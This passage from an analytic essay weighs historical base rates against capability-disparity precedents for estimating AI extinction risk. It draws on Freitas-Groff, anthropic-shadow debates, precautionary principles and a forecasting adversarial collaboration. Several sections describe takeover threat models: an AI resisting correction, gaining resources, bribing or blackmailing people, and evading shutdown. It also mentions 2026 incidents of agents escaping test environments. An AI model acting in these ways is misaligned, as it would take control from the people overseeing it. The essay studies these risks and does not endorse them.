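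Another objection is that the estimate depends on what counts as a case. The first two rows of the table cover the same history, yet the estimate falls from 5.0% to 0.6% because the second row counts each invention separately. Atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles all threatened the same nuclear war, and the same deterrence, treaties and luck prevented it, so counting them as three separate survivals exaggerates the evidence. The danger of that war also isn't over, since thousands of warheads still exist.

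A skeptic might prefer to count every invention. With 10,000 cases the formula gives about 0.005%, but nearly all of those inventions, like the zip fastener, couldn't have killed everyone. Counting only threatening inventions is more sensible, though it requires judging which ones were threatening, and Freitas-Groff admits that his selection was subjective.

The calculation also assumes that AI has the same chance of causing extinction as the inventions before it. Someone who has eaten nine kinds of wild mushroom without falling ill has learned something about wild mushrooms, but not much about a tenth kind that resembles a death cap. A person who thinks AI is unlike anything before it might count only machines more capable than people. Then N is zero, and the formula returns the 50% that went into it. A reader of Freitas-Groff's post made a similar complaint and worried that his figures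 would create a false sense of security.

### Whether survivors can learn from surviving

Some researchers think that a record without extinction is even weaker evidence than these objections suggest. If an invention had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to count it, so people looking back will always find that humanity survived, however dangerous its history was. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this problem when discussing natural disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005).

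*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses a simple model to show how survival biases the record. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in a given period, and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption, 5 have one that humans survive, and 45 have one that kills everybody. Only 55 worlds still have people to study the rocks, and only 5 of those had an eruption. The survivors would find a frequency of 1 in 11 when the true chance was 1 in 2, so they would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5.

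If P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, the size of the error is:

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

As Q approaches zero, the error grows without limit. Ćirković and his colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in history-based probability estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

They applied this to the cosmic-ray argument for the safety of particle colliders. One of the feared accidents was vacuum decay, in which space itself would collapse into a lower-energy state and destroy everything in reach. No one could have survived such an event, so in their view the long survival of the Earth and the Moon was not evidence that such events are rare. They preferred the method that Tegmark and Bostrom had used. If these catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this, Ćirković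 and colleagues estimated that such catastrophes happen in our galaxy less than once in a billion years.

If the argument is right, and we apply it to inventions that would kill everyone if they went wrong, then surviving nine of them is no evidence of safety. Freitas-Groff's estimate would have stayed at 50% instead of falling to 5%, and the skeptics could no longer rely on humanity's survival, the one fact about history that everybody accepts.

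The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks the argument is mistaken. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and that it doesn't matter in itself that we could not have had different evidence. He compares two studies of a Mediterranean diet. In one, a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who follow the diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is nearly worthless as evidence, since he would have found ten centenarians even if the diet were quite unhealthy. In the other, he picks ten young people at random, and all ten live to be a hundred. This is good evidence for the diet, even though nobody who had died could have been among the centenarians in either study.

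Thomas thinks our own survival could resemble the second study. He imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from a safe distance. She would have existed whether or not the Earth's volcanoes killed everyone, so she can clearly learn from our survival. If she has seen many generations pass without such an eruption, she should conclude that they are rare. But a human with the same geological records knows everything she knows about volcanoes. The only difference is that each knows which of the two they are, and that has nothing to do with how often volcanoes erupt.

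When survivors count their own survival as evidence alongside the eruptions they saw, their best estimate of the eruption rate is the frequency they observed. The 5.5-fold error does occur if eruptions have a 50% chance in each period, because survivors would then typically see far fewer. But it doesn't follow that survivors who see few eruptions should conclude that the chance is 50%. In an example where humans survived 22 periods with two eruptions, their chance of lasting that long would have been about 2 in a million if eruptions had a 50% chance in each period, but about 15% if the chance was 1 in 11. Their survival is therefore very strong evidence for the lower rate, and Thomas accuses the 2010 paper of neglecting this evidence.

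Rose (2024) started a discussion of the paper, under the same title, that contains an even simpler case. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be one half or one tenth, and people survive the first year. The probability of the higher risk then drops from 50% to 5/14, or about 35.7%. The commenter who worked this out showed that the two leading theories of how to reason about one's own existence both give that answer if there is one planet and it lasts at most two years. Another commenter found that with two planets, one of the theories gives 38.5%.

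That leaves very little of the 2010 argument. The probability would stay at 50% only under a rule that treats longer survival as no evidence of safety, and the first commenter knew of nobody who defends such a rule. Scott Alexander, who also took part, concluded that the argument might still hold if there are many planets and one accepts some strange assumptions. Thomas seems to me to have the better case, so the skeptics can count their nine survivals as evidence of safety.

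His reply still doesn't make them strong evidence about AI. Both papers are mainly about natural hazards, for which it makes sense to assume a roughly steady rate over long periods. Thomas says at the outset that we have little to go on for new kinds of catastrophe caused by future technology.

### Disasters that leave survivors

For most disasters the dispute doesn't matter. If people are certain to survive an event, Q is 1 and the error in the 2010 formula disappears. Even if an event had a 50% chance of happening and a 10% chance of killing everyone when it did, it would look only about 6% rarer than it was. Famines, wars, reactor accidents and epidemics leave plenty of witnesses, so skeptics and their opponents can both use those records without worrying about missing observers.

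The same is true of a permanent loss of control, as long as people would still be alive to notice it. Machines have never taken lasting control of a human society, and we would know if they had. But until recently no machine could have tried, which limits what that record can show.

A skeptic who moves from extinction to lesser disasters can no longer claim a clean record, because tobacco, leaded petrol and the bombing of cities all killed or injured enormous numbers of people. But there are enough such cases, unlike extinctions, for researchers to plot how often disasters of each size occur and extend the curve to larger ones. Freitas-Groff used this method for biological attacks and estimated very small chances of killing eight billion people.

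He also tried this method on a database of AI incidents. Some of the curves he fitted put the yearly chance of AI killing eight billion people at essentially zero, and one put it at about 1 in 10,000. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit. The database held at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed people, and probably fewer than ten, so he considered the exercise uninformative about extinction. Anyone who argues that AI's small accidents so far show it won't cause a huge one is making the same kind of extrapolation, usually implicitly.

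### When an alarm is worth heeding

None of these probabilities is enough to decide what to do. An alarm that is probably false may still be worth acting on, as anyone who has bought fire insurance knows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe, gives the standard relation between probability and severity: the expected loss from a disaster is its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens. If a precaution would completely prevent the disaster, it is worth taking when:

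probability × loss > cost of prevention

Suppose a disaster has a 10% probability and preventing it costs 1 unit. If the disaster would cost 100 units, the expected loss is 10, so prevention is worthwhile. If it would cost 5, the expected loss is only 0.5, so it is better to take the chance, even though the alarm is just as likely to be true. Prevention breaks even when the probability equals the cost of prevention divided by the loss from the disaster, which is 1% in the first case and 20% in the second.

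A count of false alarms doesn't by itself show that acting on alarms is a mistake, because that also depends on what acting costs and how much damage it prevents. If there are twenty alarms, nineteen of them false, and acting on each costs $1 million, then acting on all of them costs $20 million. That is worthwhile if it prevents $100 million in damage from the true alarm, but not if it prevents only $5 million. Worries about the phonograph were closer to the second case. Nobody should have paid much to prevent the phonograph, even if there was a fair chance that it would do some harm.

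The same arithmetic explains how a burden of proof can favour the side that is less likely to be right. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take the ratio literally, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. The threshold is that high because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Since ignoring a true alarm about extinction is worse than acting on a false one, the threshold for acting should be well below one half, though how far below depends on how burdensome the precaution is.

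The harm from false alarms is easy to underestimate. The 1976 swine flu vaccine killed some of the people who received it, and fear of overpopulation contributed to mass sterilisation in India. If fear of nuclear power kept coal plants running, as many skeptics believe, then it also contributed to the harm from their smoke. With AI, the greatest harm from a false alarm might be that medicines and other discoveries arrive late or never. False alarms also make people slower to respond to later warnings.

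Precautions rarely work completely. If a disaster would cause a loss of 100, a pause in AI development that lowered its chance from 10% to 8% would be worth 2, not the 10 that eliminating the risk would be worth. A restriction that increased the danger, for example by driving the work to less careful developers, would do net harm however high the stakes were. Some skeptics expect AI restrictions to have this effect. But if they also argue that forecasts about AI are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they can't be very sure of this forecast either.

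Unreliable forecasts are a problem for the whole calculation. Grossi distinguishes risk from uncertainty. In the usual sense of the words, a roulette player faces risk, because the odds are known, while people deciding about AI face uncertainty. Still, a range of probabilities is often enough to make a decision. Across the range of Freitas-Groff's estimates from past inventions, 0.6% to 6.3%, a fully effective precaution is worthwhile if the harm it guards against is more than about 167 times the harm it causes, and not worthwhile if the ratio is less than about 16. People need to agree on the probability only when the ratio is somewhere in between. The loss from human extinction would surely be more than 167 times the cost of a safety testing programme. The comparison with a worldwide halt lasting decades is less obvious, because the halt itself might cause a great many deaths.

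### Precaution and permissionless innovation

Governments seldom do this arithmetic for each new technology. They more often rely on a general rule about who has to prove what, and two such rules are well known.

The precautionary principle comes in weaker and stronger forms. Governments adopted a weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A group of scientists and activists agreed on a stronger form in the 1998 Wingspread Statement, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out an activity.

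The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends the opposite default in his book *Permissionless Innovation*. He thinks people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. He especially worries about policy based on worst cases, because a society that forbids everything that might go badly also loses the benefits those things might have brought. Those losses are hard to see because nobody campaigns for undiscovered benefits, such as a new cure.

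The strongest form of the precautionary principle sets a standard that no technology can meet. By the calculation above, a developer who wanted to show from history alone that an invention had less than a 0.1% chance of causing extinction would need more than 499 comparable inventions that had not caused it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more broadly that precautions have dangers of their own. A principle that forbids anything that might do serious harm would therefore also forbid many precautions. For example, the nitrites in cured meat, one of Hansen and Tickner's cases, may be harmful, but they also prevent botulism.

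A demand for proof of danger can be just as impossible to meet. If skeptics accept only a past human extinction as evidence that a technology can cause one, nobody can ever provide that evidence, because nobody would survive to present it.

Thierer accepts that some advance restrictions may be justified where a harm is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Extinction would be irreversible and catastrophic, but most warnings about AI concern systems that don't exist yet, so by his test the danger might not count as tangible or immediate until shortly before it was too late to act. His rule works well when problems appear early, stay small and can be fixed, as most problems with consumer products do. Leaded petrol is a harder case for his rule. Governments eventually removed it, but that didn't help the children it had already harmed.

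The weak precautionary principle seems to me the better default for extinction and permanent loss of control, since nobody can fix either later. It covers only cost-effective measures, so people still have to weigh the downsides of a false alarm. For fraud, bad products or disruption at work, Thierer's default is more attractive, and a government could reasonably adopt both.

### Alarms with unlimited stakes

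Many skeptics distrust this reasoning because it seems to let anyone win an argument by claiming a large enough harm. If the loss from extinction is infinite, then any chance above zero produces an infinite expected loss, which justifies any precaution. The man who sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider could have used this argument to demand that it stay closed forever, and someone else could use it to block even a household appliance by claiming that it might end the world.

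Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but he can always name a reward large enough to outweigh your doubts. Most people think handing over the wallet would be a mistake, though they disagree about why.

Treating extinction as an infinite loss would not even settle whether to build AI. Someone could reply that AI might save humanity from an asteroid or an engineered plague, so not building it also carries some chance of extinction. Both choices would then have an infinite expected loss, and comparing them would favour neither.

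The simplest remedy is to treat the loss as finite. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone amounts to eight expected deaths. That justifies spending some money on checking a particle collider, but not abandoning it. A 1% chance, as a reader of Freitas-Groff's post pointed out, amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and no ordinary industry could run that risk.

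But finite numbers can still be enormous. If we also count ten quadrillion people who might live in the future, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of ten million lives, and the collider looks indefensible again. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that the formula for expected loss doesn't supply an agreed value for humanity's future, because that value depends on moral choices that differ from person to person.

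Another remedy is to set a minimum standard for alarms. We could ignore dangers below some probability, or require a mechanism that relevant specialists still take seriously after examining it. Any such cut-off is somewhat arbitrary and would occasionally exclude a true alarm. But it removes the veto and still allows us to consider unlikely dangers that aren't absurd.

Freitas-Groff concludes that the risk from AI is not a case of Pascal's mugging, because his reference classes give a chance of extinction between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, which is much too high to dismiss as a trick with large numbers. The estimate from past inventions can't support that conclusion alone, though, because it would give roughly the same 5% to any new invention that somebody could describe as a threat to humanity. In 2008 it would have given the Large Hadron Collider about a 5% chance of causing extinction. Physicists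 were right to put the chance far lower, because they had evidence from cosmic rays.

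## Choosing between technology alarms and capability disparity as the precedent

An estimate based on past inventions applies to AI only if AI is like them. Many people who fear AI prefer to compare it to the arrival of a more capable species. When humans were that species, many other large animals fared very badly.

### The gorilla comparison

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the comparison its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage that Freitas-Groff quotes, Bostrom says that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans dominate them because humans have cleverer brains. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. If machines became more intelligent than people, he argues, our fate would depend on the machines in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem.

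The AI researcher Richard Ngo set out the assumptions behind it in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He calls it the second species argument, because humans would become only the second most powerful species on Earth. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
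4. They will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

The case of gorillas shows that a species can lose control of its future to cleverer agents with other priorities, even if nobody sets out to conquer it. This supports only the inference from the other three claims to the fourth. It isn't evidence about whether people will build machines cleverer than themselves or what goals those machines would have.

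The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the danger from AI seriously but thinks this argument is "far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice has never depended on chimpanzees, so a large gap in intelligence is evidently not enough. Humans may have crossed some threshold that chimpanzees didn't, perhaps when they acquired language and could build on what earlier generations had learned. Anyone who uses the gorilla comparison then has to argue that AI would cross that threshold too. They can say that today's language models learn from humanity's accumulated writing, so the models start with much of what took us thousands of generations to collect. But libraries contain that writing too, so containing it isn't enough to make something dangerous.

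Another objection is that gorillas didn't design humans, whereas people design AI, choose what to train it on and can test it before release. This is a real difference, and Freitas-Groff gives it as a reason the species figures might be too high. How much it helps depends on whether designers get what they want. Humans have shaped the character of other species, such as dogs and cattle, and those animals are fairly obedient. But the designer was more capable in every such case, so these cases don't show whether a less capable designer would stay in charge.

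### From extinct animals to a probability

Freitas-Groff tried to quantify the comparison by estimating the chance that a newly dominant species wipes out a given large animal. About half of megafauna species (very large animals, such as mammoths and giant ground sloths) died out shortly after humans arrived, so the chance is 50% if humans are the only case that counts. But humans may be exceptionally destructive. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of the others has ever caused an extinction. The chance falls to 6.25% when averaged over all eight, and to about 0.1% when averaged over some 450 primate species.

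He repeated the exercise with other measures of loss. For genera, which are groups of closely related species, he divided by the four genera of great apes and the 72 genera of primates.

| What died out, or is expected to | Humans only | Averaged over great apes | Averaged over primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
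| All mammal species, over the next century | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The figures in the top row differ by a factor of 450, though they all come from the same extinctions. The reason for dividing is Carlsmith's chimpanzee example, which shows that a clever species can arrive and leave its neighbours alone. Whether to divide depends on how far one expects AI to surpass people. An AI as far ahead of us as we are of mammoths belongs in the first column, and one that is only somewhat cleverer than people might belong in either of the others.

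Scientists still disagree about how many of the megafauna died because of humans and how many because of a changing climate. Megafauna are also the animals that fared worst, while rats, pigeons and cockroaches have prospered alongside people. Anyone who picks mammoths to show what happens to weaker species is therefore selecting on the outcome, just as skeptics do when they pick coffee and trains. Freitas-Groff partly corrects for this by including all mammals, and birds on islands that people colonised. Each species of predatory mammal that people introduced to these islands raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, but introduced plant-eating mammals didn't raise it.

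One could also object that humans wiped out animals by hunting them and spreading disease, which AI would have little reason to do. Freitas-Groff replies that these are particular ways a species can expand and use its surroundings without regard to its neighbours, and that AI might do that by other means. His reply is reasonable, but it makes the class very broad. He mentions that cyanobacteria may have frozen the whole planet, and that burrowing worms may have helped kill off some of the earliest animals. Neither was intelligent, so if they belong in the class, it covers any powerful newcomer, and intelligence matters less to the danger than Bostrom's argument suggests.

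To estimate the risk within fifty years, he also had to decide how fast AI would act. Early humans took thousands of years to cause extinctions. An AI that acted at that pace would cause essentially no comparable extinctions in fifty years, but one whose pace depended on its computing power might cause all of them in that time. He gave weight to both possibilities.

His averages for the two classes are as follows.

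| Chance of human extinction within fifty years | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| From the arrival of a more capable species | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| From a threatening invention | 3.94% | 2.78% |

The species class looks nearly twice as dangerous as the class of inventions under the arithmetic mean, but only about a fifth as dangerous under the geometric mean. Another part of Freitas-Groff's document gives slightly different species figures, 8.24% and 0.91%, but the choice of mean reverses the order there too.

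The reason is that the species estimates are so spread out. Suppose there are only two, 50% and 0.1%. Their arithmetic mean is about 25%, and the smaller estimate hardly affects it. For the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff multiplies the odds and takes a root. The same two estimates, as odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 999, average to about 1 to 32, or 3%. His estimates for inventions all lie between 0.6% and 6.3%, so the choice of mean matters much less for them.

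Preferring the species class to inventions therefore doesn't commit a person to a higher estimate of the risk. Within the species class, the choice of mean alone changes the estimate almost thirteenfold, more than switching classes does with either mean. The figures for inventions are no firmer, because they depend heavily on a starting assumption of 50%.

These numbers are about extinction, while Bostrom's point was about control. Freitas-Groff gives separate figures for the share of resources that a dominant species takes. His fifty-year averages for that share are 6% by the arithmetic mean and about 0.01% by the geometric mean. Humans, for instance, use about half of the world's land, but people and their livestock make up only about 4% of animal life by weight. None of these figures measures control very well, because gorillas could have most of central Africa to themselves and still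 depend on whether a government decided to build a road through it.

He also considers governments and corporations as a milder precedent. They can do things that no individual can, so they are arguably the only superhuman agents we have met so far. On his measures, they control between about 5% and 50% of resources, and people have survived them. That offers a skeptic limited comfort, because organisations consist of people and can't do without them.

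### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "reference class tennis", had been arguing about it for years with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In 2005 they exchanged emails under the title *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that an outside view needs past cases that are almost like repeated draws from a single source. He said analogies don't qualify because people tend to choose them after deciding what the answer should be.

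Hanson (2005) thought this was far too strict, and that people could learn something from almost any set of cases. For example, they could collect predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and count how often the events happened. Yudkowsky asked why they shouldn't instead use predictions by people whose names end in "N", such as Robin Hanson. Hanson replied that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it. Similarly, he said, simple linear formulas often beat experts' intuition, although the world isn't linear.

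By 2008 Hanson had his own outside view about intelligent machines. He counted perhaps four times when growth had suddenly become much faster: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He extrapolated from the size of the earlier jumps and suggested that the economy might double every week or two after the next one. He also warned readers to expect excuses for treating the next jump as an exception.

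Yudkowsky accepted in his response, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, that the outside view works for homework, where the cases closely resemble each other. If a student has promised three times to finish about ten days early and each time has finished a day or two before the deadline, we can ignore the next promise. But he argued that animal brains, farming and factories differ enormously from each other, and that a machine that improves itself differs from all of them.

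He said he could choose a reference class too. He would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that people who expect little to change will look foolish. But whatever happened, somebody could claim afterwards to have chosen the right class. A sudden takeoff would resemble the origin of life, a general economic acceleration would resemble the start of farming, and if nothing happened, the predictions would resemble a failed prophecy. He preferred to reason about causes and accept that his predictions would be vague.

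Hanson objected in the comments that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. He said that inside views differ from outside views in degree, since they rely on more theoretical ideas and longer chains of inference rather than on surface features that everybody knows to be useful. He asked Yudkowsky to consider how well others had done when reasoning with abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement". Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to stop arguments, but said the 2008 post had made further argument look like vanity.

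Yudkowsky is right that a handful of very different events can't give a very reliable frequency. But by his standard, neither the gorillas nor the railways can set a default presumption or move the burden of proof, though the gorillas can still illustrate how intelligence leads to control. If we follow Hanson and accept crude comparisons, both precedents count, and the skeptics' list of inventions is at least longer. It is inconsistent to dismiss the railways as a loose analogy and then treat the gorillas as a base rate.

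The essay *Taboo "Outside View"* similarly argues that people too often extend the good reputation of reference-class forecasting to other methods also called the "outside view". Kahneman's textbook teams are good evidence that textbooks take longer than their authors expect, but not that comparing AI with apes or with coffee works equally well as a way to forecast.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky suggested listing the events behind each class, without their labels, and asking how much we can learn from them about the new case. Answering that requires identifying which features of the old cases produced the outcome.

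### An attempt to find the source of the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) summarises an eight-week project in April and May 2023, in which eleven people worried about AI and eleven skeptics tried to work out why they disagreed. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

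The full report, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, gives these median answers.

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
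| Evaluators find AI that can replicate, gather resources and evade shutdown, by 2030 | 1% | 25% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups barely changed their estimates. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI after GPT-4's release, a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments.

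The definition of catastrophe covered extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. It did not cover a future in which billions of people live comfortably and machines make all the important decisions. The question about displacement comes closer to that. Participants estimated when AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023, which is almost exactly the gorilla comparison. The median skeptic expected this to happen, but more than four centuries later than the median concerned participant did. Some participants may not have thought it a bad outcome.

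Rosenberg and colleagues found no sign that the groups had misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of their disagreement either. Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most useful was the one about replication and shutdown: whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find all three abilities in AI operating "in the wild". For a typical pair of opponents who started 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points. A "yes" would push that pair further apart, with the concerned forecaster rising from 22.9% to 30.5% and the skeptic from 0.20% to 0.22%. The median skeptic would react more strongly, raising the estimate about tenfold to 1%.

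The skeptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals when humans arrived. Concerned participants were readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. One commenter on the institute's summary thought the different starting points explained this. Nobody has ever built a machine more intelligent than people or a technology that could kill everyone, the commenter argued, so skeptics can point to history, while anyone who expects a break with it has to make a longer argument. Another commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records probably isn't good enough.

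That is a fair warning, but those records come mostly from questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of making century-long predictions. The organisers also picked participants because they disagreed strongly, so the medians don't represent forecasters or AI specialists in general. Participants in such projects fairly often fail to converge. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who answered a question about changes in belief reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

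A related project at the institute builds trees of conditional forecasts about AI, but most of the questions from 2023 can't be scored until 2030. In 2026, AI agents broke out of their test environments in several incidents. These are relevant to the question about METR but don't settle it by themselves, because evaluators would have to conclude that AI had all three abilities.

### What made earlier technologies manageable

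Rosenberg and colleagues identified four long-term disagreements behind the gap: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant field, how often it will develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and how well society will respond. These correspond fairly closely to the features that made earlier technologies manageable. Trains, chemicals and power stations had no aims of their own, people survived their failures, governments could withdraw them, and there was time to adapt. If AI shares these features, earlier technologies are a better precedent for it than the extinction of the mammoths.

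The choice of precedent depends most on whether the technology has aims. Leaded petrol stayed on sale for decades because companies defended it, but the petrol itself had no aims. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues explain how AI might differ. It is hard to specify exactly what we want, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold. Staying in operation, keeping its goal and gaining resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal, so it might seek those things whatever its makers had asked for. It might also resist when people noticed that it was doing the wrong thing and tried to correct it, and it would probably succeed if it had by then made itself far more intelligent than they were.

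Some skeptics in the collaboration expected AI to remain a tool, with effects more like those of the internet. Others accepted that it might act on goals but thought that only a small fraction of possible goals would require everyone's death. One asked who would bother to hunt down every last cockroach. This is a good answer to the idea that AI would hate us, but the concerned participants also worried that an AI might accept killing people as a side effect of doing something else. Humans didn't plan to exterminate most of the animals they have wiped out. Cockroaches survive us because they are small and can live on scraps, but people need a lot of room, as mammoths did.

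Skeptics have a stronger case on whether people would survive a failure. Killing everyone is extremely difficult, and several skeptics thought it would take great advances in robotics that were unlikely before 2100. Even a superintelligent machine might be unable to break into military computers if many nearly as clever machines had reasons to stop it. The concerned participants answered that an AI could bribe, blackmail or persuade people to act for it, and that a government might misuse a system and then lose control of it. These replies make a loss of control easier to imagine than extinction, because robots seem less necessary for taking charge of institutions than for killing everyone.

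Governments withdrew CFCs and leaded petrol once they decided to. Withdrawal is harder when the product is software that anyone can copy, and harder still if whole industries depend on it or the system resists. Even without those obstacles, it took almost a century to get leaded petrol out of the world's cars. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because of its cost or a deliberate decision. The median concerned participant gave 4%.

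The two groups differ by four hundred years on how long people will have to adapt. The skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that machines couldn't do, delays in deployment and slow progress in robotics. The concerned group expected AI to speed up its own development, so that machines roughly equal to people would soon be followed by much better ones. The concerned group's own precedent gives the skeptics some support. Africa lost a much smaller share of its large animals than the Americas or Australia, and a common explanation is that African animals evolved alongside humans and learned to avoid them. If AI's abilities grow gradually, people may be more like the elephants of Africa than the mammoths of North America. However, evolution is slow, and the elephants had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt.

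### What made humans dominant

A similar test applies to the precedent of capability disparity. Humans came to dominate other animals because they could plan, learn a wide range of skills, pass on knowledge through language, and cooperate in large numbers. They also had hands, needed no help from the animals they displaced, and wanted the same land. If all of this were true of AI in relation to people, the failed alarms about railways would give little reason to presume that AI is manageable.

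AI already has some of these capabilities. When one copy of a model acquires a skill, every other copy can use it at once, which is faster than people can learn it in school. Many copies can also work on the same problem. The groups in the collaboration agreed that AI would probably exceed people in nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, so they hardly disagreed about planning and learning.

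They disagreed much more about whether AI could do physical work and survive without people. Several skeptics cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, are often hardest for machines. An AI also depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Humans never depended on mammoths in this way. An AI's dependence on people is the best reason to group it with earlier technologies for now, since an AI that killed the people who run the power stations would soon stop working.

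But dependence may not last. The commenter who listed historical precedents in the skeptics' favour included one about supply chains, that none has ever been automated from end to end. Companies are trying hard to automate more of the chain, and each step weakens that precedent. A newcomer can also dominate while depending on local help. Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec Empire in 1519 with only a few hundred Spaniards. He won because tens of thousands of the empire's enemies fought on his side and smallpox killed many of its defenders. His allies had their own reasons for helping, and they also ended up under Spanish rule.

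Conquests also show that a fairly small advantage can be enough to win. The losing side usually survives, though often in terrible conditions, so conquests are better evidence about loss of control than about extinction. But the conquerors were people who wanted land, gold and power, and the main dispute is whether AI would want anything comparable.

The test doesn't put AI clearly in either class. A system that waits for instructions, runs on hardware that people control and fails in limited ways belongs with the inventions, even if it is brilliant. A system that pursues its own goals for months, copies itself and maintains its own supplies would have most of what made humans dominant. AI could be the first kind of system today and become the second in stages, so a base rate drawn from past inventions may fit one decade's systems but mislead people about the next decade's.

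### Mixing the two classes

Somebody who can't decide between the classes doesn't have to. They can give each class a weight, according to how likely it is to be the right one, and add up the results:

overall chance = (weight of class A × chance in class A) + (weight of class B × chance in class B)

Suppose we are 90% confident that AI belongs with inventions and that, if it does, its chance of causing extinction is the 0.6% that Freitas-Groff got by counting inventions singly. Suppose we give the other 10% to the species class, where the chance is 30%. Inventions then contribute 0.54% and species 3%, so the overall chance is about 3.5%. That is nearly six times the figure for inventions alone, and about 85% of it comes from the class we thought was probably wrong. Even a 1.4% weight on the species class would bring the total to 1%.

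So even if AI is probably like other technologies, it doesn't follow that its risk is about the same as theirs. To stay close to 0.6%, a skeptic has to be almost certain that the species class is wrong, or show that the risk within it is low.

A skeptic could reply that the 30% is unsupported, because nobody has observed how often encounters with superior machines lead to human extinction. The nearest figure in Freitas-Groff's tables is the 34% of large and medium-sized mammals that died out after humans arrived, and it falls to 4.3% when we count the other great apes. If we replace the 30% with his arithmetic mean of 6.69%, the mixture gives 1.2%. With his geometric mean of 0.52%, it gives 0.6%, the same as without mixing. More broadly, the skeptic could object that anyone can make a mixture frightening by adding a class with a made-up high number.

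This reply is correct about the 30%, but the 0.6% has the same weakness, because it depends on Freitas-Groff's starting assumption and on counting each invention as a separate survival. His other ways of counting inventions gave figures as high as 6.3%. The skeptic could also object to how the two figures are combined, since averaging the odds geometrically, with the same weights, gives about 0.9% instead of 3.5%. But that method is better suited to combining several rough estimates of the same quantity. If exactly one of the two classes is right and we don't know which, the ordinary weighted sum is the correct rule.

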